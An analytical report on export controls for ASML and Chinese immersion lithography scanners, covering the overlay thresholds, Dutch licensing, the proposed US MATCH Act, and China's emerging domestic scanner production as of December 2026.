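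The American rules define NAND with 128 or more layers as advanced, so a scanner with a resolution of 220 nm or worse can do some, but not all, of the work on an advanced-node chip. The wires that carry data from the cells are much denser, and YMTC also uses immersion scanners.

The American end-use rule can still require a licence for a dry scanner going to an advanced Chinese fab, but it usually doesn't apply to Dutch and Japanese machines with little American content.

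### Immersion scanners outside both bands

ASML no longer sells an immersion scanner with a DCO above 2.40 nm, so anyone who wants an NXT:1965Ci or an older model has to buy it used.

The older models differ widely. The XT:1700i of 2006 had an NA of 1.2 and exposed 122 wafers an hour. *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography* (2007) reports an NA of 1.35, a single-machine overlay of 4.6 nm and 131 wafers an hour for its successor, the XT:1900i. The 4.6 nm was a demonstrated result, so the machine would be outside both bands even if regulators judged it by its best performance. The NXT:1950i, which Raaijmakers dates to 2010, improved overlay to 3 nm and output to 175 wafers an hour. GlobalSpec's *ASML Optics Datasheets for Lithography Equipment* also lists the XT:1700Fi, for resolutions of 50 nm and below, and the XT:1900Gi, for 45 nm and below. The datasheets don't show that either machine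 is still for sale.

The roadmap's total overlay requirements, 6.4 nm for the 28 nm node and 4.8 nm for 14 nm, give a rough idea of what these scanners can do. The table again assumes the other errors are independent.

| Scanner | Single-machine overlay | Room for other errors, 28 nm node | Room for other errors, 14 nm node |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XT:1900i | 4.6 nm | 4.4 nm | 1.4 nm |
| NXT:1950i | 3 nm | 5.7 nm | 3.7 nm |
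| NXT:1965Ci | 2.5 nm | 5.9 nm | 4.1 nm |

All three have more than enough overlay accuracy for 28 nm logic and can print its 90 nm metal pitch in one exposure. The XT:1700i is less suitable because its NA is 1.2, so that pitch needs a k1 of 0.28, which is at the practical limit. It is well suited to the 40 nm node, where the tightest pitch is around 120 nm. A dry scanner would need a k1 of 0.29 for that pitch, which explains why immersion became the normal choice at 40 nm.

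The NXT:1950i and NXT:1965Ci could also work at 14 nm, which falls within the US definition of advanced logic. Supply limits these purchases, because a Chinese buyer can get a machine only if another fab gives one up. At most 45 of the 343 immersion scanners in the CTS count of deliveries to China could be these models.

Nikon sells few immersion scanners. It sold 11 in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next, according to Tom's Hardware. It plans to deliver a prototype of a new model by 2027.

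### Second-band scanners under licence

ASML's remaining product for this market is the NXT:1980Fi, which prints 20% more wafers an hour than the NXT:1980Di.

I found no published list of Dutch licences for second-band scanners, but the deliveries are good evidence that the government has been granting them. CTS estimates that Chinese companies bought 89 NXT:1980i scanners in 2025, which ASML could not have exported without licences.

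ASML's accounts support this independently. The company doesn't break down its Chinese sales by type of machine, but its worldwide figures set a minimum. The investment research firm Zacks gives the following shares of ASML's system sales in 2025:

| Type of machine | Share of worldwide system sales, 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| EUV | 48% |
| Immersion | 42% |
| Dry, 193 nm | 2% |
| Dry, 248 nm | 4% |
| 365 nm | 1% |
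| Measuring and inspection | About 3% |

China accounted for 33% of ASML's system sales that year and 36% in the last quarter, according to the market research firm TrendForce. None of these sales were EUV scanners. Dry scanners and measuring machines could make up at most 10 of the 33 percentage points, even if Chinese fabs had bought every one that ASML sold worldwide. At least 23 points must therefore have been immersion scanners. That is at least 70% of China's spending on new ASML machines and at least 55% of ASML's immersion sales by value. The CTS estimate of 89 machines is consistent with this, since it is 68% of the 131 immersion scanners that ASML sold in 2025.

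In 2025, Chinese fabs therefore spent most of their money for ASML machines on equipment that needed a licence, and only a small part on dry scanners that didn't. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* describes Chinese demand for DUV machines as stronger than expected. Worldwide, immersion sales rose while sales volumes of all three dry types fell.

These figures don't show which fabs received licences. Many of the machines probably went to mature logic and memory fabs, because 89 scanners in one year is far more than Huawei's AI chips require. Keeping those machines out of advanced production depends on the licence conditions and on someone checking that the fabs comply.

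China's share of ASML's net sales has fallen in 2026. It was about 16% in the first half, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), and 14% in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware. In October, ASML still expected about 20% for the full year, as Zhang (2026) reported in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Reaching 20% would require a share of about 24% in the second half if total sales are similar in both halves.

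The drop in China's share from 33% is smaller than it looks, because the 2025 figure is a share of machine sales, while the 2026 forecast is a share of all sales, including servicing. ASML's sales to other countries are also growing quickly with demand for AI chips, which lowers China's share. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026, as many as in 2025, but has not published how many will go to China. It plans to raise immersion capacity by 30% in 2027 and is considering another 30% for 2028.

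Chinese fabs also need ASML to keep the machines running. Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, has said the company can service most of its machines in China but cannot use American spare parts that are under export controls.

### The industry ministry's list

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published the specifications of two Chinese-made scanners in September 2024, days after the Netherlands extended its controls. TrendForce's *China's MIIT Unveils Latest Domestic DUV Equipment, Faces Challenges for 40nm Processes* (2024) explains that the scanners appear in a catalogue of 286 kinds of equipment whose use the government wants to encourage with subsidies. The South China Morning Post noted that the ministry did not name the manufacturers or say how many wafers the scanners can process an hour.

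| | Resolution | Overlay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese 248 nm scanner | 110 nm | 25 nm |
| ASML NXT:870, 248 nm | 110 nm | 7.5 nm matched-machine |
| Chinese 193 nm scanner | 65 nm | 8 nm |
| ASML XT:1460K, 193 nm dry | 65 nm, or 57 nm with polarised light | 3.5 nm single-machine, 5 nm matched-machine |
| Upper limits of the second band | 45 nm by the legal formula | 2.40 nm single-machine |

The ministry's resolution figure describes what the machine prints, so it isn't directly comparable with the legal limit. The catalogue doesn't give the NA, but printing 65 nm with 193 nm light takes an NA of at least 0.74, and a dry lens can't have an NA above 1. If the 193 nm machine is dry, the formula therefore gives it a legal resolution between 48 and 65 nm, above the 45 nm limit. Its overlay is more than three times the upper limit of the second band, and worse than that of ASML's immersion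 scanner from 2007.

According to TrendForce, the scanner's 8 nm overlay does not mean it can make 8 nm chips, contrary to some early commentary. TrendForce said that 10 nm processes need an overlay of 3 nm or less and 7 nm processes need 2 nm or less, and it thought the scanner would struggle even at 40 nm. Multiple exposures could in principle take the scanner below 55 nm, but the poor overlay would make the yield unmanageable.

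A calculation supports that judgement. With two litho-etch steps, an overlay error of 8 nm uses up the roadmap's whole 12% tolerance at a pitch of 133 nm. The scanner can already print a pitch of 130 nm in one exposure, so a second litho-etch step would not produce a finer pitch. Self-aligned doubling would still work for lines, but the cuts in those lines would have the same overlay error.

Lithography is behind the other equipment in the catalogue. The ministry lists Chinese machines for etching, deposition and resist coating that can handle critical layers at 28 nm or better, and polishing machines for 14 nm. But a catalogue meant to promote sales may leave out prototypes, and by 2024 Chinese companies were already working on immersion lithography.

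### Chinese immersion scanners in 2026

The oldest Chinese scanner maker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), built a prototype 193 nm scanner, the SSA600, in 2011 but never sold it regularly. In late 2023 one of its shareholders announced that SMEE had developed a machine for making 28 nm chips, then withdrew the statement. SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed equipment maker, showed etching and deposition machines at a Shanghai trade fair in 2025 but no scanner. A government contract that the press reported as a lithography breakthrough in December 2025 was for a 248 nm machine with a resolution of 110 nm, according to Tom's Hardware.

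The first Chinese immersion scanners came from Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which had disclosed nothing about its work. The company was established in August 2023 and has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital from two state-owned shareholders. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters in July 2026 that Aishengna had begun mass production. It had absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier affiliate. SMIC had been testing Yuliangsheng's immersion prototype since September 2025.

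The Information, a technology news outlet, reported two days earlier that the then-unnamed maker planned about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were to receive the first ones. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) then reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five. These volumes are low for "mass production". Reuters's source expected the machine to need more testing and called it far from a match for ASML's models.

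Aishengna has not published an NA or an overlay figure, so outsiders can't compare the machine with the thresholds. They can infer something about its resolution from the 28 nm target. That node's tightest pitch is 90 nm, a half-pitch of 45 nm, so a scanner that prints it in one exposure also meets the 45 nm legal test. The target is little help in estimating overlay, because a 28 nm process tolerates a total error of 6.4 nm. A machine could be good enough for 28 nm with twice the error that the second band allows.

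Five machines are less than 4% of ASML's immersion output for 2026. Twenty would be less than a quarter of the number of NXT:1980i scanners that China bought in 2025, and each would probably expose fewer wafers than an NXT:1980i. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase pointed out that volume production depends on yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers, which a handful of deliveries can't establish.

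A scanner also needs equipment and materials that China mostly imports. Tom's Hardware lists the main gaps:

- **Resist.** Chinese suppliers hold under 1% of the market for 193 nm immersion resist. One of them, Xuzhou B&C, has products for 45 to 28 nm, but its chairman expects mass production of the country's core advanced resists to take five years.
- **Coating and developing.** These machines connect directly to the scanner, and Japan's Tokyo Electron has about 90% of the market. China's Kingsemi has reached 28 nm and is working on 14 nm.
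- **Lasers.** Beijing RSLaser has a 193 nm prototype for scanners at the 90 and 65 nm nodes, which is not powerful enough for 28 nm immersion.

It is unclear whose laser and lens are in Aishengna's machines. According to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026), SMEE said in November 2026 that its own new scanners for wafer production were moving into volume production and that more than 90% of their key components were Chinese. That would reduce the risk of a foreign supplier cutting SMEE off, but the Chinese parts may not be as good as the ones they replace.

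Even a mediocre immersion scanner would be useful to Chinese fabs. They could use it for layers at a pitch of 80 to 100 nm, which need immersion resolution but only one exposure, and keep their ASML machines for critical layers. CXMT particularly needs more immersion capacity as it expands. Tom's Hardware reports a projection that it will reach 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 40,000 in 2020.

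Forecasts of when China will have a better machine vary. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in June 2026 that China would have a commercially viable immersion scanner for 7 nm between 2032 and 2038, with a median of 2035. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, told the Global Times that domestic lithography would gradually become competitive between 2028 and 2030. He did not specify a node, so both forecasts could be right if the first competitive Chinese scanners are used for 28 nm chips.

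## Would a different line work better?

Every immersion scanner ASML still sells falls in one of the two bands, so a new one needs a Dutch licence whatever its overlay. The 1.50 and 2.40 nm limits now mainly determine which list and which American rules apply, and they leave some older machines uncontrolled. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would remove the overlay limits for sales to China and treat all immersion scanners alike.

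### Objections to an overlay limit

A fab can't realistically change a scanner's wavelength or lens, so the scanner's resolution stays the same after the sale. But its overlay can get worse as parts wear, or improve through upgrades like those reported in China.

Defenders of the limit can reply that an export rule has to be based on a machine's condition when it leaves the country, and that governments can control later improvements separately. The Dutch and American lists currently have a specific entry for upgrades that raise output, but none for upgrades that improve overlay. A new entry could cover parts, software and services that lower a scanner's DCO. It would need a baseline, because routine maintenance also lowers the DCO of a worn machine. If the baseline were the scanner's original specification, say 1.6 nm, a repair that brought it back from 2.0 to 1.6 nm would need no licence,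 but an upgrade to 1.4 nm would.

Another objection is that ASML supplies the figure that decides the legal status of its own products. It could also sell a version with deliberately worse overlay, as Graphien suggested. Governments could reduce this discretion by specifying which statistic to use, how many wafers to test and how much of each wafer to measure. These rules could also move some machines, such as the NXT:2000i, from one band to the other.

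Slightly worse overlay also makes chips more expensive without making any node impossible. At the 7 nm node, the NXT:1980Di leaves about 0.1 nm less room for other errors than the NXT:2000i, and no fab would abandon a process over that. The difference is larger across the whole second band, as Mack and Adel's 5 nm example showed.

Raising a fab's costs may be useful in itself, because a fab that throws away more chips delivers fewer. This argument is weaker when the customer is a company like Huawei, which has lost access to TSMC and has to pay whatever SMIC's chips cost.

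Neither test measures speed, which determines how many wafers a fab can expose. But speed is as useful for making washing-machine controllers as for making AI chips, whereas overlay at least roughly tracks how demanding a chip the scanner can print.

### The case for a number

A numerical limit is easy for exporters to check, and several governments can adopt the same one, as the Netherlands, the United States and the EU have done with 1.50 nm. A well-placed limit can also avoid restricting trade in equipment for mature chips.

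A rule covering all immersion scanners would also be easy to check and share. It is easier to tell whether a scanner has water under its lens than whether its DCO is 1.4 or 1.6 nm, and Japan's list already describes the equipment as "ArF-wet". But an overlay limit can leave some immersion scanners unrestricted.

The 1.50 nm overlay limit protected sales of the NXT:1980Di to mature fabs until the Dutch government added the second band. Since then, Dutch licensing policy, rather than the limit, has protected most of this trade.

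### What the alternatives would catch and miss

| Criterion | What it would catch | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower DCO limit, such as 1.00 nm | The NXT:2050i and later models | The NXT:2000i and the NXT:1980i family, which can make 7 nm chips |
| Higher DCO limit, such as 3.00 nm | Both present bands, plus the NXT:1965Ci and NXT:1950i | The oldest immersion scanners |
| End use or named fab | Any scanner, even a dry one, going to an advanced fab | Buyers that hide their plans or change them after delivery |
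| Throughput above 200 wafers an hour, with the 45 nm test | Modern immersion scanners | Slower machines, which a fab can buy in larger numbers |
| Every immersion scanner | All new and used immersion machines, including those for mature chips | Dry scanners and machines already in China |
| Parts and servicing | Machines already in China | Work by local engineers with parts they already have |

Lowering the DCO limit would release machines that are good enough for 7 nm production. Raising it would not add any scanners from ASML's current catalogue, because all of its immersion models are already below 2.40 nm. A higher limit would, however, stop ASML from selling a new scanner with its overlay worsened to 2.5 nm, and it would cover more used machines. But the Dutch rules apply only when a machine leaves the EU, so a higher limit would have no effect if a South Korean fab sold an old NXT:1965Ci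 to a Chinese one. A limit high enough to include the XT:1900i, at 4.6 nm, would cover almost the same machines as a rule for all immersion scanners.

A test based on end use would most closely match what governments say they want to prevent, but a fab can switch from mature to advanced chips after the machine arrives. A list of named fabs is easier to apply but goes out of date as fabs gain new processes. SMIC, for example, is reportedly licensing its 7 nm processes to Hua Hong.

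A throughput limit would have to be very low to constrain China's AI chip production. Huawei's target for 2026 needs roughly 10 million exposures, which the 90 or so immersion scanners that China bought in 2024 could complete if each ran at about 13 wafers an hour instead of 275. A milder limit would only make fabs buy more machines, and running them more slowly could improve their overlay.

Servicing controls affect scanners already sold to China, which export limits can no longer reach. They could also matter more than a small difference in overlay at the time of sale. If poor maintenance let an NXT:1980Di's overlay drift from 1.6 to 2.4 nm, the share of chips with at least one incomplete cut would rise from about 5% to 98% in Mack and Adel's example, which assumes 100 million cuts on each chip. A fab could offset some of this with wider cuts and selective etching, and how fast a scanner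 would drift is unclear. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, says that yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, but gives no source.

### What the MATCH Act would cover

Representative Baumgartner of Washington state introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April 2026. Its original text covers all immersion DUV scanners "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Two senators from each party introduced a companion bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 13 April. It omits that phrase but also covers "all" immersion DUV scanners. According to his office's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive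 Chipmaking Equipment*, the ban applies to tools for both advanced and older chips.

As introduced, both bills work in two ways:

- **By equipment.** The government would require a licence, and as a policy refuse it, for selling or servicing an immersion scanner anywhere in China. Existing fabs that foreign companies own and operate are exempt. Samsung and SK Hynix could therefore keep buying scanners for their present Chinese fabs, but not for new ones.
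- **By customer.** Fabs belonging to SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, CXMT or YMTC would lose access to nearly all equipment within reach of American rules, whatever they make. This would include most dry scanners, since the bills claim jurisdiction over foreign machines that contain chips made with American technology.

The customer rule also covers affiliates, joint ventures and partners in technology-transfer agreements, so it would apply to a company that licensed SMIC's process. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* presents this as closing "entity-specific loopholes". But an exporter may have no way of knowing about a private agreement between two Chinese companies.

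Lawmakers narrowed the bill within weeks. Freifeld reported for Reuters on 16 April that a scaled-back version still restricted ASML's immersion scanners throughout China. Tom's Hardware reported in *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* that an amendment removed the blanket ban on cryogenic etching machines, which etch at very low temperatures, but kept the core proposals.

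The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Baumgartner's substitute text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would also require officials to review parts for possible controls. Its examples include DUV light sources, optics, lasers and the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers.

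### Servicing

The bills as introduced define servicing broadly to include repairs, installation, calibration, software updates, training, process adjustments and remote advice. Many of these affect overlay, so the Act would cover improvements that the present overlay limits don't.

The original bills require a licence for servicing and set a policy of refusing it. In the part about allied countries that don't adopt matching controls, the committee substitute would still require a licence to service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, but it drops the policy of refusal. Elsewhere, the substitute says applications must be "reviewed under the same standard". This could mean that servicing faces the same presumption of denial as exports, or only that the United States and its allies must use the same standard as each other.

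The December version may also be softer. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators replaced an outright servicing ban with a requirement for American permission. The source is a small news site, and the negotiators had not yet released the final text. A licence system would let officials allow basic repairs while refusing work that improved a scanner's overlay or speed, but they could also use it to refuse all servicing.

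### The deadline for allies

As introduced, the Act gives allied countries 150 days to adopt controls with the same practical effect. If they don't, the Commerce Department must apply American controls to their machines. Officials could do this by claiming jurisdiction over the machines or by restricting the American parts inside them. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that a company that kept servicing machines in breach of the rules could in theory face fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology.

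The versions differ on the deadline:

| Version | Deadline for allies | Longest extension | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House and Senate bills as introduced | 150 days | 90 days | 240 days |
| House committee substitute, April 2026 | 240 days | 60 days | 300 days |
| Defence bill version, according to Faisal | 150 days | Not reported | Not reported |

Negotiators may have restored the shorter deadline, or reporters may still be using the figure from the original bill. The longer deadline could let Chinese fabs buy more scanners before it takes effect, a risk that the bill mentions. At the 2025 rate of 89 machines a year, they would receive about 37 NXT:1980i scanners in 150 days and 59 in 240 days. The extra 22 machines would be slightly more than the Chinese manufacturer Aishengna plans to build in 2027.

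The Senate bill puts more emphasis on diplomacy. It describes an agreement with allies, helped by "positive incentives", as the best route. Before the United States could act alone, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomatic channels and that further delay would harm national security. Under the original House bill, they would only have to list the countries that had not adopted the controls.

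### Status in December 2026

The Act was not yet law in early December. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Baumgartner had proposed this in June in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip export bills to the defence package, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported, citing Politico. Faisal identifies the MATCH Act as one of the three bills and says Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval supporters needed.

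Five days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego had called the Act too broad and said it might miss the defence bill unless Congress amended it in time. He still expected enough support for tighter controls on China. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington that week to try to stop the Act.

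### What would happen to 1.50 and 2.40 nm

If all immersion scanners come under the same control, a machine's DCO would no longer affect whether ASML can sell it to China. An NXT:2150i and a used XT:1700i would face the same policy of denial. The overlay limits would still matter for destinations outside the Act. A scanner going from the Netherlands to Taiwan or South Korea would need a Dutch or EU licence according to its band. The limits could also matter for China again after five years, when the Act expires.

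The Dutch government could meet most of the Act's requirements for new scanners without changing its limits, because it already requires a licence for every immersion scanner ASML sells. It would only have to start refusing licences for most Chinese buyers, since the Act accepts licensing policies that have "the same practical effect" as its own controls. It would need to change the list only for older models outside both bands. For new machines, the dispute is therefore mostly about who decides on licences and how strictly.

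### Why the sponsors want it

The sponsors argue that Chinese companies exploit gaps between American and allied controls. American toolmakers face restrictions that foreign competitors don't, and the bill would also reduce that disadvantage. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, says weaker allied rules let Chinese chipmakers import hundreds of older DUV machines and use multiple patterning to make advanced chips. It thinks ending servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

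SMIC's 7 nm chips support the argument about multiple patterning. The forecast about servicing is harder to assess. Independent engineers have reportedly upgraded scanners for Chinese fabs, and they might also keep some machines running with parts taken from other machines.

In *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast said that without these tools China "can't make their own chips" and probably won't be able to for years. This overstates what a ban on new sales could do, because ASML and others have already delivered more than 340 immersion scanners to China. IO+ also reports, again without a source, that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion. If so, servicing controls would affect them sooner than a sales ban would.

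### Why the Dutch government rejects it

The Dutch government objects mainly to American jurisdiction over Dutch exports. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November that the foreign ministry had told Politico each country should set its own export rules. The ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". According to IO+, the government prefers to decide case by case and to coordinate controls voluntarily. It also fears that the Act would damage European industry and speed up China's development of its own equipment. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

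Case-by-case licensing lets the Dutch government approve a sale to a mature fab and refuse one to an advanced fab. But outsiders can't easily judge how strict it is, because the government doesn't publish its licensing policy. The Act's supporters can cite the 89 scanners delivered in 2025 as evidence that licensing is not strict enough, while defenders of licensing can reply that many of those scanners probably went to mature fabs.

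Estimates of how much a servicing ban would cost ASML differ. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15% and operating income by 16 to 17%, according to IO+. Based on ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, the lost revenue would be €4.6 to €4.9 billion. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the usual estimate of service revenue at risk at only $1 to $1.5 billion, and total Chinese sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Dassen's figure therefore probably includes new machines that Chinese fabs would stop buying if ASML could not maintain them.

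China could retaliate by restricting exports of raw materials. IO+ also reports that foreign companies could face heavy penalties under new Chinese decrees if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could therefore be penalised in China if it broke a contract there to comply with American rules.

### Would a ban speed up Chinese scanners?

In October, Dassen said the Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, Zhang reported. ASML has an interest in this argument, but it is plausible. If Chinese fabs can't buy an NXT:1980Fi, they have more reason to accept a worse domestic scanner, which would give its maker revenue and production experience. Critics cited by IO+ also say that fabs cut off from maintenance could take their ASML machines apart and copy them.

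Representative John Moolenaar, one of the sponsors, told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that China will "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market. If he is right, continued sales would only delay the loss of ASML's Chinese business while helping Chinese chipmakers.

Dassen and Moolenaar could both be right, because a ban might speed up a programme that would continue anyway. China's programme is more than a decade older than the Act. In the short term, Aishengna also seems to be limited by production rather than demand, since Chinese fabs could probably use several times as many scanners as it plans to build in 2027. A ban would immediately give it more customers, but not better lenses or lasers.

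Independent evidence on timing is limited. The AI Futures Project, which has no stake in scanner sales, forecast that a commercially viable Chinese immersion scanner for 7 nm chips would arrive between 2032 and 2038, with a median of 2035. That suggests a ban could restrict China for years, but it doesn't show how much a ban would speed up the scanner's arrival. If Congress passed the Act in December 2026, it would expire in December 2031, just before that range begins. Even if the ban brought the scanner forward by a few years from the median, China would still lack one for most of the time the Act was in force. The speed-up could matter more for 28 nm chips, because Chinese scanners are already nearly usable for them and most of the buyers are mature fabs.
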